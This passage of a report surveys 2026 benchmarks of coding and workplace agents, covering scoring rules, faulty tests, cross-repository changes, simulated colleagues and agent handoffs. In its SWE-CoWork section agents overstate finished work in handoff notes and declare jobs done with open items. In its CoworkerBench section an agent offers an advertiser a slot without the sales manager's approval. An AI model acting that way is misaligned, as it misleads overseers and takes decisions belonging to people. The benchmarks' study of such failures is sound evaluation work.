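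Current agents score much lower on this measure. *SWE Atlas* (2026) tests agents on questions about code, test writing and refactoring, and even the best configurations score 30% to 50% lower when all three trials must pass. Vrdoljak and colleagues ran each of the 100 ExpertCrowd-SWE tasks five times. Opus 5.5 earned full marks at least once on 47 tasks and all five times on 9, while GPT-6 Astra did so at least once on 36 and all five times on 15. Vrdoljak and colleagues suggest Opus for a user who can run several attempts and verify them, and GPT-6 Astra for one who needs a single attempt to be right. A user who runs several attempts needs a reliable way to recognise a good one, but the agents that reviewed finished work in BOBA did little better than chance.

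These figures leave out some unfinished work. Vrdoljak and colleagues discarded and repeated any run that hit the limit on steps or output, including 27 by Opus 5.5 and 55 by Gemini 3.8 Flash. This is defensible for comparing what models can do, but a user whose agent runs out of steps also has an unfinished job.

### Do strict scores punish long tasks?

Adding requirements to a task lowers the rate at which agents meet all of them, by the same arithmetic that applied to BOBA's chains of requests. An agent that meets each of twelve independent requirements 95% of the time will meet all twelve only about 54% of the time (0.95<sup>12</sup> ≈ 0.54). A 20% success rate on a benchmark with fifteen checks per task is therefore not comparable to a 20% rate on one with five, and a low rate does not by itself show that agents lose track of what they are doing in long tasks.

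The assumption that checks pass or fail independently is often wrong, though, as ClawMark's results show. Its tasks have between 6 and 29 checks, with an average of 15.4. If each of Sonnet 4.6's checks had passed independently 75.8% of the time, the model would have completed a fifteen-check task about 1.6% of the time, and even a six-check task only 19% of the time. It actually completed 14% of all 100 tasks, so its failures must be concentrated in some of them. Its scores by type of work are consistent with this, averaging 89.1% on real estate and 41.7% on project management. Strict scoring does make long tasks look worse, but by much less than multiplying the pass rates of individual checks would predict.

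Partial scores also have a weakness, because they depend on how the grader's author divides up the work. Suppose the shop's grader has nine checks on the orders service and one on the website. The agent's original change scores 90% even though customers see blank pages. If the grader instead has one check on the service and one on each of the four clients, the same change scores 20%, and full task success is zero in both cases.

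A strict score also fails the whole task when any single check fails, even a badly written one. *ClawMark* acknowledges that one brittle check can have this effect, and it reports both scores partly for that reason. Stripe counts only necessary criteria, which is a sensible compromise if its engineers have chosen them well. A payment page should fail outright if it charges the wrong amount, but perhaps not if it has a clumsy label.

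### Tests that require too much or too little

A more serious objection is that some "failures" are correct work that the tests reject. According to OpenAI, this happens because the tasks are drawn from problem reports and pull requests that were part of long exchanges between people, so the description, code and tests don't always match when taken out of that context. Dan and colleagues reviewed all 731 public tasks in SWE-Bench Pro and repaired or removed 480 of them. In 141 tasks, the main fault was that the tests depended on behaviour, names or files missing from the instructions. They fixed 119 of these by adding the necessary detail and dropped the other 22.

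One such task came from vuls, a program that scans computers for security weaknesses. The agent had to make it list the applications installed on a Mac. When an application's name could not be read, two agents used the folder name, "Sample.app", as instructed. The hidden test required "Sample", because the original programmer's code happened to remove the ".app" ending. No agent had solved this task before the repair. Once the repaired instructions mentioned the ending, all five agents that Dan and colleagues tried solved it.

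Claude Opus 5 solved 638 of the 642 tasks that remained after all the repairs (99.4%). The public fixes are older than the models, so memorization may have raised the score. Even so, the result is a reason not to treat a low score on an unrepaired benchmark as a measure of unfinished work. Strong agents rarely fail on tasks in a single repository when the request states everything the tests check.

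Real requests are seldom so complete. The manager at the shop never mentioned the website, and a benchmark that added "also update the website, the app and the billing export" to the request would no longer measure whether the agent looks for them. Under a workable rule from Vrdoljak and colleagues, task authors may rely on unwritten conventions that an agent can discover in the repository, but not on facts that appear nowhere in it. The shop's grader could then require a working website if the agent has access to the website's code. It could not require the service to store a missing country as an empty string if nothing in the request or the code points to that choice. WideSWE revised some of its hidden tests, which matters when reading its results on downstream clients.

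Tests can also be too weak. Dan and colleagues classified 34 tasks as having this problem and discarded all but one. In a task from flipt, a tool for switching software features on and off, the agent had to add a cache, which stores recent results to avoid repeating work. The tests checked only how the code handled errors, so a cache that never stored or returned anything would have passed.

### Would a maintainer accept it?

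A change can pass good tests and still be unacceptable to the people responsible for the code. METR's *Research Update* (2025) tested an agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects, and the agent passed the human developers' tests in 38% of runs. METR's researchers then reviewed 15 of the changes by hand and judged none of them ready to merge, including four that had passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor or missing documentation, and one did not do its main job correctly. The researchers estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to fix each of these four. The model dates from early 2025, so the result is weak evidence about current agents, but it shows how much a test suite can leave out.

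METR's larger study, in which maintainers rejected about half of the changes that passed the tests, used stronger methods. The maintainers did not know whether a person or an AI had written each change. They accepted 68% of the human-written changes, so METR divided every merge rate by 68%, which turned a raw rate of 34% into 50%. After this adjustment, the agents' merge rates were still 24 percentage points below their test scores on average. The gap was much the same when METR counted every change that a maintainer rated more than 80% of the way to being mergeable, so fussiness over final details is unlikely to explain it.

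METR's maintainers also reviewed a few changes that had failed the tests, and found a wrongly rejected change for only one of 27 issues. But OpenAI's audit of the same benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, found material faults in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of the 138 problems it examined, according to Vrdoljak and colleagues. Both findings can be true, because a faulty test does not reject every good solution and METR's sample was small. Given these findings, one cannot treat the test score as a simple overestimate and correct it with a fixed discount.

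Vrdoljak and colleagues tried to build the maintainer's judgement into the grader. Each task's author marks some checks as blockers, which a change must pass to be worth merging. If a blocker fails, the grader caps the score at a level such as 0.60, however many other checks pass. Fourteen tasks also have gates, conditions such as leaving the project's own tests untouched, and failing a gate reduces the score to zero. For a task with cap κ, the rule is:

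- **A gate fails:** the score is 0.
- **A blocker fails but every gate passes:** the score is the partial score or κ, whichever is lower.
- **Every gate and blocker passes:** the score is the partial score.

*Introducing FrontierCode*, from Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin, describes a benchmark with a stricter rule: a solution passes only if it clears every blocker.

Blockers and gates lowered the score in about one in ten of the 3,495 runs on ExpertCrowd-SWE. They reduced Opus 5.5's overall score by only 3.7 points, so most of the points it lost were for ordinary requirements it had not met. In an extreme case, a task about cancelling jobs in the task queue Asynq, Opus 5.5 scored zero in all five runs, while DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a much weaker model overall, averaged 75.6%.

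Such rules have to fit the request. A gate against editing existing tests would give the shop's agent zero for updating the test that reads `address`, even though the new field name required that edit. To guard against such mistakes, Vrdoljak and colleagues confirm that the author's solution scores 1.0 and the untouched code scores 0. For 35 tasks, they also confirm that a different valid solution passes.

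A blocker covers only what its author thought to include, and these authors wrote for one repository at a time. An engineer who knows the orders service thoroughly might require every order to keep its postcode, but not think of the billing export that another team runs at night.

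## How often do agents change one component and leave its clients behind?

To count how often agents leave a client behind, researchers need tasks that span several repositories, with hidden tests in each. Wang and colleagues published such a benchmark, WideSWE, in September 2026. Its 120 tasks come from changes that developers had already merged in 41 software ecosystems, which are groups of repositories that support the same product, platform or technology. The tasks require substantive changes in two repositories in 107 cases and in three repositories in the other 13. In 96 tasks, one repository supplies something that another uses, as in the shop's problem. In the other 24, several repositories need the same change, such as versions of one library for different programming languages.

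The agent gets one request and a workspace with the repositories it should change, usually mixed with others from the same ecosystem (a median of three, and at most 20). It must work out which ones to change. Hidden tests check each repository that needed changing, and a task counts as solved only if all of them pass.

The tasks are not a random sample of programming work. Wang and colleagues searched 1.73 million pull requests and found that 6.3% linked to another repository in the same ecosystem, sometimes only in passing. In choosing new features to include, they favoured changes to running behaviour, protocols and data formats over mechanical updates. Jobs like the shop's, where each client needs a fairly simple edit, are therefore probably underrepresented. The results show how agents handle demanding changes across repositories, but they do not measure how often everyday changes leave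 a client out of date.

### What the agents delivered

Seven pairings of model and harness attempted the tasks, and each fully completed between 10.83% and 42.50% of them. The table converts the published percentages into numbers of tasks out of 120.

| Model and harness | Solved | Missed a necessary change | Recognised a change but did not deliver it | Edited every repository, but the result failed |
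|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-sol, Codex | 51 | 26 | 2 | 41 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max, Claude Code | 45 | 16 | 4 | 55 |
| Claude Opus 5, Claude Code | 42 | 20 | 5 | 53 |
| GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Code | 39 | 25 | 1 | 55 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, Claude Code | 32 | 27 | 7 | 54 |
| GLM 5.3, Claude Code | 24 | 29 | 9 | 58 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Code | 13 | 40 | 56 | 11 |

The third and fourth columns cover tasks in which at least one repository that needed a substantive change did not get one. Their sum is the closest we have to a count of clients left behind. It is 28 tasks, or 23% of the total, for GPT-5.6-sol in Codex, and between 17% and 32% for the other configurations except Gemini. Two researchers independently classified the failures using the final code and the record of each run, and agreed on 91.2% of them.

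The count includes some runs in which the agent changed nothing. On a task involving Sentry's command-line tool and its plugin for the Dart language, GPT-5.6-sol diagnosed a missing option in the tool and offered a workaround, but changed neither repository. It did not notice that the plugin needed changing too.

The same configuration completed at least one repository in 83.33% of tasks, almost twice the share of tasks it completed in full. In 48 of its 69 failures, one repository passed all its fail-to-pass tests while another did not. The agent left a required repository without a real change in only 28 of the 69 failures, so in at least 20 of the 48 partial successes it had edited every required repository and had not forgotten a client.

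Agents rarely broke what already worked. With GPT-5.6-sol in Codex, every pass-to-pass test still passed in 91% of the repositories that had such tests. So a neglected client in these tasks usually lacks new functionality, unlike the shop's website, which loses functionality it had.

Faulty grading and the age of the models may account for some of the failures. Wang and colleagues revised the hidden tests in 88 of the 120 tasks, mostly to remove requirements that were not in the request. One inherited test, for instance, required an error message to contain the words "generator must be", although the request specified only the type of error. Two researchers had to approve each revision, and the revised tests still rejected the old code and accepted the developers' solution. Without these revisions, the tests would have rejected more correct work.

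GPT-5.6-sol is also no longer among the strongest models. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) reports results on the company's own benchmark of ten tasks from private business codebases. GPT-5.6-sol succeeded in 16.2% of attempts, compared with 33.8% for GPT-6 Astra in the same harness and 38.8% for Claude Fable 5.1 in Claude Code. The benchmark is small and does not isolate work across repositories, but current models would probably do better on WideSWE than the table suggests.

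### How the failures happened

An agent can go wrong early, as GPT-5.6-sol did on the Sentry task. It had to give the Go, Python and Ruby software kits a shared rule for when a program may continue a trace, the record that follows one request through several programs. The agent wrote, "The target is the Go SDK", and later opened the Python kit's tracing code only as a reference for its Go work. The Go kit passed all 14 of its fail-to-pass tests, while the Python and Ruby kits passed none of their 35.

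An agent can also inspect the right code and wrongly decide that it needs no change. A task on Swagger, a set of tools for describing APIs, required fixing both a user interface and the library it uses. GPT-5.6-sol read the library and concluded that it "already repeats actual JavaScript arrays correctly". It fixed only the interface, which passed both of its tests. The library failed all five of its tests because the public route for building a request still mishandled the inputs.

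GPT-5.6-sol rarely failed to deliver work it had recognised as necessary, but it did so in a task on the game engine Godot. It stated that the fault lay in Godot code that called a second repository, the Native SDK. It then added a new function to the Native SDK, which passed all 11 tests, but never changed the Godot code that was supposed to use the function. In another task, it recognised that two libraries of interface components, Base UI and Material UI, both needed a repair. It fixed Base UI and a problem with that library's test setup, then ended the run without changing Material UI.

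Gemini 3.8 Flash failed this way in 56 tasks, but it had seldom finished one half and dropped the other. In 46 of them, it was still investigating, planning or running preparatory checks when the run ended. One task asked it to make one program compress its messages and another accept the compressed messages. It planned both changes and made 113 calls to read or search files but implemented neither change, so this failure has little in common with the orders example.

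In the largest group of failures, the agent edited every repository, but the result still did not work. One example is the Symbolicator case, where both sides used a plain name instead of structured information. The agent ran Symbolicator's tests, and all 18 passed. However, one test helper left the new field at its default value and another test filled it with a plain name, so neither used the kind of data that real requests would contain. Symbolicator passed only one of its six hidden fail-to-pass tests, while the other two repositories in the task passed theirs.

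Some failures in this group are also omissions, but they occurred within a repository the agent had edited. On a task covering Sentry's Python and Ruby SDKs, the agent applied a rule about preserving existing data to two of the Python SDK's integrations but missed a third, Celery, which kept overwriting the data. Claude Opus 5 moved the Rust language's build system to a new way of handling warnings but did not update `bootstrap.py`, one of its startup scripts. Counting only untouched repositories therefore understates how often agents fail to update a dependent part of a system.

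The harness also affected the results. GPT-5.6-sol solved 51 tasks in Codex and 39 in Claude Code, although it averaged more model requests per task in Claude Code (135, against 87). It left a required repository without a real change about equally often in both, in 28 tasks in Codex and 26 in Claude Code. Codex's advantage came from tasks where the model edited every required repository, of which 41 failed in Codex and 55 in Claude Code. In one task, though, the model stopped early only in Claude Code. The task involved the web framework Rails and its companion Propshaft. In Codex, the model went back to the request after Propshaft's tests had passed and extended the change to Rails, while in Claude Code it stopped at Propshaft.

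### Poor coordination, or just two jobs?

An agent working across two repositories has two chances to fail, so it solves whole tasks less often than it completes single repositories, as with long chains and strict scores. In two-repository tasks, GPT-5.6-sol in Codex completed 63.08% of the repositories and solved 42.99% of the tasks. If success in one repository were independent of success in the other, it would have solved about 40% of the tasks (0.6308<sup>2</sup> ≈ 0.398).

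The published rates also make it possible to work out how many tasks ended half finished.

| Repositories completed, out of two | Expected if independent | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 43 tasks | 46 tasks |
| One | 50 tasks | 43 tasks |
| Neither | 15 tasks | 18 tasks |

If the agent habitually finished one repository and dropped the other, there would be more half-finished tasks than expected by chance. There were slightly fewer, though with 107 tasks the difference could be due to chance. On the 13 three-repository tasks, the agent completed 66.67% of repositories. If success on each repository were independent, it would be expected to solve 29.6% of these tasks (66.67% cubed), or about four, and it solved five (38.46%). Thirteen tasks are too few to show how performance changes as the number of repositories grows.

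This calculation does not rule out poor coordination. A repository that the agent never edited counts as failed, so if agents tend to overlook repositories, that has already lowered both the 63.08% and its square. Tasks also differ in difficulty, so the two repositories in a task are likely to succeed or fail together. This should push full success above the square even when the agent coordinates its work no better than chance, and a modest coordination problem could be cancelling part of that effect. A better comparison would be the agent's success rate when given one repository at a time.

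### One run for the whole task, or one for each repository

Wang and colleagues compared joint and separate execution using GPT-5.6-sol in Codex on 89 tasks whose requests could be worded identically in both conditions. In joint execution, one run had access to the whole workspace. In separate execution, each required repository got its own full run with no access to the others, and the task counted as solved only if every run succeeded.

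Joint runs solved 36 tasks (40.45%) and separate runs solved 32 (35.96%). Twelve tasks were solved only in joint runs and eight only in separate runs, so the overall difference could easily be chance. The success rates for single repositories were closer, at 61.78% for joint runs and 60.73% for separate runs. On balance, handling the whole request did not make the agent worse at its parts.

The averages are similar, but they combine two opposite effects. In the joint runs, the agent failed on 73 repositories, 20 of which it had left untouched. When it worked on each of those 20 separately, 12 passed every test. That 60% success rate is about the same as for repositories in general, so the skipped work was apparently no harder than the rest. The 12 included Material UI and both of the neglected Sentry kits. If the agent had completed those 12 in the joint runs without losing any others, its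 success rate would have been 68% instead of 62%. Of the 53 repositories it had edited without success, only five passed in separate runs.

By contrast, 19 repositories passed only in the joint runs, where the agent could consult the neighbouring code. One task, in the Ansible ecosystem, required a reporting tool to collect information about jobs run by a separate service. In the joint run, the agent read the service's code first and wrote a query with the right tables and the right name for the start time, `started_at`. The agent that had only the reporting tool searched for the service's data model, could not see it, and submitted a query with a different table and a field called `started`. In a task from the web framework Symfony, two repositories had to implement the same behaviour. The agent in the joint run compared the two versions and corrected a difference between them. In the separate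 runs, the code passed its local checks, but both repositories still contained errors.

Separate runs did better on bug fixes (13 of 29 solved, against 10) and worse on new features (19 of 60, against 26). This pattern is plausible, because a bug can often be found and repaired in one place while a feature may depend on decisions made in the other repository, but the samples are small. The separate runs also used about three times as many model requests, so part of what they recovered may come from the extra requests rather than the narrower assignment. Separate runs also require someone to know in advance which repositories to assign, and the shop's manager did not know this.

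### When the agent gets only the right repositories

CrossSWE, a benchmark by Chen and colleagues that appeared in November 2026, gives agents a workspace containing only the participating repositories and a problem statement that spells out the behaviour required across them. Agents therefore don't have to search for the relevant repositories, though they can still neglect one. Of the benchmark's 171 tasks, 165 involve two repositories.

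GPT-6.1 Sol solved 58.48% of the tasks, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 52.63%, Claude Sonnet 5.5 50.29%, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next 45.03% and GLM-5.3 Flash 43.86%. The best result is 16 percentage points higher than the best on WideSWE, but the models, harness and tasks all differ, so the gap does not measure how much having to find the right repositories lowers an agent's score.

Chen and colleagues also read failed runs and assigned each one a main cause. For GPT-6.1 Sol, 44.2% of failures came from inconsistency between repositories, meaning incompatible interfaces, protocols or build products. The share was 41.2% for Claude Sonnet 5.5, 40.7% for GLM-5.3 Flash and 29.2% for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. For those last three models, about another quarter of failures came from leaving out required functionality. The inconsistency category is broad because it includes related compilation failures. Still, the finding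 agrees with WideSWE, where the best configuration failed most often after editing everything it should have.

GPT-6.1 Sol scored 64.55% on the easier, one-sided versions of these tasks. If the two sides of a task were independent jobs, its expected score on the full tasks would be about 42% (64.55% squared), but it scored 58.48%. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 52.63%, compared with a predicted 38%. Adding the second repository evidently lowers an agent's score much less than adding a second, unrelated job would.

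That is not surprising, because an agent that understands the problem on one side already understands much of it on the other, and an agent that changes both sides can choose how they communicate. The square therefore predicts results on this benchmark poorly. The drop of six to nine points between one-sided and full tasks is a more useful measure of the difficulty the extra repository adds.

### Breaking changes in real pull requests

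The changes in both benchmarks were already known to require work in several repositories. In ordinary work, an agent may change an interface without anyone having listed its clients. Ferdous, Chowdhury and colleagues looked for such interface changes in pull requests to open-source Python projects (*Safer Builders, Risky Maintainers*, 2026). They took the pull requests from AIDev, a public collection of agents' pull requests on the code-hosting site GitHub (Li, Zhang and Hassan, *AIDev*, 2026). After selecting five types of work and excluding tests and examples, they had 23,333 file changes by agents and 36,991 by humans.

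The detector reconstructed the code before and after each edit and parsed both versions into syntax trees, which represent a program's structure. It then searched for 17 patterns that can break a caller, such as a removed function or a changed parameter. It found at least one in 3.45% of the agents' file changes and 7.40% of the humans'. Counted by pull request, the rates were 11.3% for agents and 21.18% for humans.

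| Type of work | Agents' file changes with a potential break | Humans' file changes with a potential break |
|---|---|---|
| New features | 2.89% | 7.74% |
| Bug fixes | 2.69% | 5.32% |
| Performance improvements | 4.12% | 0.90% |
| Refactoring | 6.72% | 4.36% |
| Chores | 9.35% | 4.95% |

Agents had a higher rate than humans in both refactoring, which reorganises code without changing what it does, and chores, which are routine upkeep. A client's owner has the least reason to expect an interface to change during these jobs. Ferdous and colleagues conclude that agents are safer than humans when building code and riskier when maintaining it. Performance work is an exception, because they class it as building and agents did worse there too.

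The comparison between agents and humans is weak, however. The humans' 1,026 pull requests contained more file changes than the agents' 4,798, so the human ones were much larger on average, and a few very large ones could account for much of the human rate. The projects also differed. The agents' pull requests came from projects with more than 100 stars, GitHub's measure of popularity, while the human ones came from projects with more than 500 (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2025, *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0*). Only 5.6% of the pull requests in that human sample were refactorings and 1.3% were performance work, so the human rates for those two types in the table probably rest on fewer than 100 pull requests each, and a language model assigned the types.

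A difference between types of work within the agents' own pull requests is easier to trust because it does not depend on the human sample. But it comes from old agents. According to *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (2026), the agents' pull requests in AIDev date from December 2024 to July 2025, and almost two thirds came from OpenAI's Codex agent. Ferdous and colleagues also counted potential breaks in unmerged pull requests, so not all of them reached users. In Li and colleagues' 2025 sample, maintainers had accepted 38% to 65% of pull requests, depending on the agent.

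The detector raises few false alarms. Two researchers checked the same 94 of its 3,538 detections, and one confirmed 90 and the other 88. They did not measure how many breaks it missed. It checks only the form of the code, so it would miss a function that keeps its name and parameters but starts returning blank addresses. It also doesn't track who uses the code, so renaming a function adds the same amount to the rate whether the developer updates every caller or none.

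## What happens when the work depends on colleagues and handoffs?

An agent that searches every repository at the shop can find the billing export, but not why the accountant wants each address on one line. Some of what a job requires is only in people's heads or in an old chat, and some of the work belongs to colleagues, so the agent has to ask them to do it. Several benchmarks from 2026 test how agents handle these situations by placing them among simulated colleagues or having one agent take over from another.

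### A software company with 26 colleagues

*SWE-CoWork* (Xuan, 2026), published in November, has 101 development assignments in 101 real repositories and 11 programming languages. Each assignment puts the agent in a simulated software company with 26 colleagues, who have different responsibilities and limited knowledge. *Coding-Agenten scheitern an Rückfragen im Team* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes the set-up. The agent starts with a brief averaging just over 200 words, along with a project board, versioned documents, chat logs and old merge requests. The decisive requirements are spread across six colleagues on average. The agent has eight hours to collect them, resolve contradictions, write and test the code, and leave a handoff note.

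Antipov (2026) reports in *На экзаменах гении, в офисе беспомощны. ИИ-программисты провалили более 90% рабочих задач* that some of the company's documents describe solutions it rejected long ago, and others contradict the developers' chats. The model GPT-5.6 Terra plays all the colleagues, who may know only part of the answer, refer the agent to somebody else or put off replying.

The assignments are also large, with reference solutions that add an average of nearly 3,000 lines of production code across 60 files. An assignment counts as complete only if the agent meets every requirement without breaking anything that already worked.

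The table shows the three best of the eleven models. For two of them, the researchers repeated the test with all the requirements supplied at the start.

| Model | Fail-to-pass tests passed, requirements scattered | The same, requirements supplied | Assignments completed, scattered | The same, supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.9% | about 79% | 8 | 8 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 63.8% | not tested | 7 | not tested |
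| Seed Evolving | 39.1% | about 55% | 1 | 1 |

None of the other eight models completed more than one assignment. DeepSeek V4 Pro typically sent its colleagues no messages, and it obtained only about 2% of the requirements they held.

### From question to delivery

Suppose the shop's billing manager knows that invoices must keep the address on one line. To meet that requirement, the agent has to find her, get an answer, write the code accordingly and confirm that it works. The researchers traced these steps for Opus 5.5.

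In an average run, Opus sent 93% of its first questions about a card (an item of work) to the colleague accountable for it. This figure covers only the cards Opus asked about, so it doesn't show how often Opus failed to ask.

Opus obtained only 64% of the requirements that colleagues held. One reason is that colleagues asked it to wait 450 times, and in 153 of those cases it never went back to them, even though, as Antipov notes, hours of working time remained. A human employee might get a reminder from the colleague or from seeing her at lunch, but an agent in a simple loop has to decide for itself to ask again before it ends the run.

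Opus also failed to correctly implement requirements it knew about. This accounted for 56% of the failed tests that the researchers could trace to a particular requirement. In 49 runs, Opus stopped before finishing the assigned work. In one project, it declared the job finished while its own notes still listed eight unresolved items.

Its handoff notes listed 826 requirements as complete, but 255 of them (31%) failed their tests. On average, each assignment had about eight requirements listed as complete, and two or three of those had not been met. Anyone taking over the work would have to retest all eight to find them.

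These percentages have different denominators, so they cannot be multiplied to estimate the share of requirements that survive from question to delivery. Cornelißen also points out that the detailed analysis covers only one model, that GPT-6 Astra classified the agents' behaviour, and that the researchers call the links between behaviour and results exploratory. The evidence that the tests failed is therefore firmer than the evidence for why they failed.

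### Why complete instructions finished no more jobs

Supplying all the requirements raised the partial score by about 16 percentage points but did not increase the number of completed assignments. Suppose an assignment has ten requirements and the agent fails four, two because it wasn't told about them and two because its code is wrong. If the agent gets the full list at the start, it may meet eight of the ten, raising its partial score from 60% to 80%. The assignment still fails because the two coding errors remain. Supplying missing information is enough to complete an assignment only if nothing else is wrong, which is unlikely in a job of 3,000 lines.

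GPT-6 Astra completed only 8 of 101 assignments, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 4% to 15%, so its lead of one assignment over Opus 5.5 could easily be chance. The unchanged totals are also compatible with a real gain of three or four assignments, so they don't show that better instructions never help an agent finish. They do make it unlikely that missing information was the main reason for GPT-6 Astra's 93 failures, because many of those assignments should then have succeeded once the agent had it.

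The low completion rate on SWE-CoWork is therefore a poor measure of how well agents work with colleagues. The partial score is a better one because it shows what GPT-6 Astra lost by having to collect the requirements itself. This comparison is still limited, because real colleagues might answer differently from GPT-5.6 Terra.

### A nine-hour day in the office

A benchmark published about two weeks later produced a much higher score. *ORGWorld* (Wong, 2026) has the agent work a nine-hour day without supervision in each of 56 simulated companies. The agent has nine business systems, a company handbook and 15 colleagues. Besides its routine duties, it has to advance a project that involves several departments and whose subtasks only colleagues can complete. New events during the day may force it to change its priorities.

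Claude Fable 5.2 solved 69.6% of the workdays (39 of 56) and Gemini 4 Carbon solved 55.4% (31 of 56). Thirteen of the 18 models solved fewer than 20%.

| | SWE-CoWork | ORGWorld |
|---|---|---|
| What the agent delivers | A large code change in a real repository | A day's duties in business systems, plus a project |
| What colleagues contribute | Requirements and other information | Parts of the project that the agent cannot do itself |
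| Who plays the colleagues | A language model | Lines written in advance, according to Barres and colleagues, whose own benchmark follows below |
| Condition for success | Every requirement met and nothing broken | Every responsibility met and no prohibited action |
| Best result | GPT-6 Astra, 7.9% | Claude Fable 5.2, 69.6% |

The difference between 8% in November and 70% in December doesn't show progress, because the two benchmarks check different things and their best results come from different models. Both score all or nothing, but ORGWorld's programs check business outcomes, deadlines and prohibited actions, while SWE-CoWork's tests run the agent's code. An agent can complete all its work and still fail an ORGWorld day by doing something forbidden.

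A more plausible explanation is that scores on SWE-CoWork are low because the coding job is so large. The experiment with complete requirements supports this, since GPT-6 Astra had nothing left to ask and still finished only eight assignments. ORGWorld suggests that the best agents can often keep track of many smaller obligations over a working day, at least when colleagues follow a script. A proper test of this explanation would run the same models on both benchmarks and vary the size of the technical work.

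The comparison among ORGWorld's 18 models is sounder because they all faced the same workdays. A company that chose one of the thirteen weaker models would see at least four in five days fail, compared with about three in ten with Fable 5.2. The score does not measure how serious the failures were, so a late report and an unauthorised payment could each count as one failed day.

### When the difficult part is the people

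The technical work in *CoworkerBench* (Barres, Mekala and colleagues, 2026) is deliberately easy. Its 100 tasks cover 60 occupations, from customer service to auditing. In each task, the agent works for one day in a simulated organisation. It starts with a position, a name, an address and a folder of background material. Work is already waiting in its inbox or arrives during the day. The 482 coworkers are language models with their own roles, authority and goals, so they can press the agent for something it should not give them.

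The researchers wanted failures to come from the agent, not the simulation. A simulated coworker acts only when the agent does something that reaches it or when the task's script triggers it. Each of the agent's turns takes 30 simulated seconds, so a slow model doesn't miss deadlines because of its speed. If a scripted event doesn't occur as written, the run doesn't count. Another model then judges 566 checks across the tasks, and 28.6% of those checks concern something the agent must not do.

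In one task, the agent is a television programming director, and a network broadcast displaces a local show. The agent has to update the listings, send the revised schedule to the department that handles advertising slots, and keep the newsroom informed. GPT-6.2 Astra, the best agent in the study, did this on all three attempts. On two of them, it also offered an advertiser a replacement slot before the sales manager had approved it. In the run that the researchers describe most closely, the advertiser replied as if the slot were available. The agent later said that no date was confirmed, but this could not undo the offer.

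This work would have passed a check of the listings alone. But the sales manager had lost a decision that was hers to make, and somebody would have to disappoint a customer. The shop's agent could make a similar mistake by telling the warehouse contractor that the new address format starts on Monday before anyone has agreed to the date.

Agents passed 92.8% of the checks they could meet alone with what they had been given, but only 69.7% of those that depended on their relationship to other people. They passed 61.3% of the checks on discretion and fairness. On tasks with both kinds of check, the three strongest configurations (pairings of a model with a reasoning setting) had 305 failed runs. In 79.0% of those runs, they passed every technical check.

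Agents did somewhat better at telling people what they needed to know. They passed 81.7% of the 266 checks on whether the right information reached the right people at the right time, and the three strongest configurations passed 91.1%. This is the closest evidence on whether an agent would remember to tell the shop's support team, though the checks cover many occupations rather than software releases in particular.

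GPT-6.2 Astra solved 68.2% of tasks on a single run. On the 94 tasks with three graded runs, it solved 84.0% at least once but only 50.0% every time. Repeating a run is little help here, because the advertiser still receives the email from the failed run. Giving models more time to reason reduced omissions of required actions by 30%, but reduced forbidden actions by only 10%. More reasoning would probably do more to help an agent remember the support team than to stop it from making an unauthorised promise.

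Another agent can't be relied on to notice the problem. Barres and colleagues had five models read runs without seeing the checks and say whether the agent had handled the day well. Four of the models objected to only 22% to 38% of the failed runs. For the two failed days in the television task, the judges approved of the agent's work in all 30 readings, and in 19 of them they mentioned the offer and considered it correct.

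The absolute scores should be interpreted cautiously. The researchers kept only tasks that at least one of four models had failed during development, so a 50% success rate does not estimate how often agents would succeed on an ordinary working day. This selection may also favour models that were not among the four. The simulated coworkers may be more patient or cooperative than people, all the organisations are small, and no task lasts more than a day. The judge was also sometimes too lenient. In a sample of 150 runs, it passed eight that human reviewers failed and failed none that they passed, so the true success rates may be somewhat lower.

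Professionals who took the agent's place without an AI assistant fully passed only 6.2% of their workdays. But they were new to the company, and their clock ran eight times faster than real time. The result shows that the tasks are demanding under those conditions, not that agents are better colleagues than experienced employees.

### Two agents on one job

Agents also work with other agents. A manager might assign the orders service to one agent and the website to another. If the first sends the postcode as `postcode` and the second writes a page that looks for `post_code`, the customer sees an empty box. Each agent's code works on its own, and its tests may not reveal that the two agents never agreed on a name.

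*CooperBench*, which appeared in January 2026, measures how much worse agents perform when they divide work this way. Its 600 tasks come from 12 open-source libraries in four programming languages, and experts wrote the tests. Two agents each receive a feature that a programmer could build independently, so the pair has a fair chance to benefit from sharing the work. But the features may conflict if the agents do not coordinate.

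A single coding agent did better than two that divided the job. Diyi Yang, the senior author, told Stanford HAI in *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* that the best agents "lose nearly half their capability" when paired. Yang concludes that the bottleneck is social intelligence rather than coding skill.

The drop is good evidence that coordination was a problem, since the agents could do more of the same kind of work alone. It is less certain that they lack social intelligence, because two agents' separate changes to the same code have to be combined, an extra step that a single agent doesn't have. A fair test of Yang's explanation would compare the agents with pairs of human programmers on the same tasks. The result predates the strongest models of late 2026.

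Dividing a job does not always hurt results as much as it did in CooperBench. In WideSWE, separate runs for each repository did about as well as joint runs, perhaps because edits in different repositories cannot conflict. The risk is probably greatest when two agents change the same code or have to invent a shared format as they work.

An organisation may not allow the obvious solution of putting one agent in charge of everything. The shop's web team may be the only people with permission to change the website, and the orders team may not be allowed to see billing data. *SWE-Team-Bench* (2026) is built around this situation. Each agent acts for a different owner and has evidence, permissions and constraints that the others cannot see, and the final code has to pass SWE-bench's tests. Agents working under such rules have to divide the work, and their success depends on how much they tell one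 another.

### Taking over from another agent

In other cases, one agent stops and another continues the work. The second agent may receive the whole history of the work, only the most recent part, or a set of notes. *Benchmarking Task Takeover Across Agent Handoffs* (Li, Maeda and colleagues, 2026) compared these options on HSC-Bench, a benchmark of 1,039 tasks.

In 300 of the tasks, GPT-5 had begun investigating a problem in a real repository, and a second model had to identify the relevant code from what it inherited. The other 739 are synthetic and require the receiver to continue a conversation, finish work with tools, or keep a progress report on unfinished coding. In one tool task, which closely resembles the shop's problem, an agent has already changed the address on an order, and its successor must continue without changing it again.

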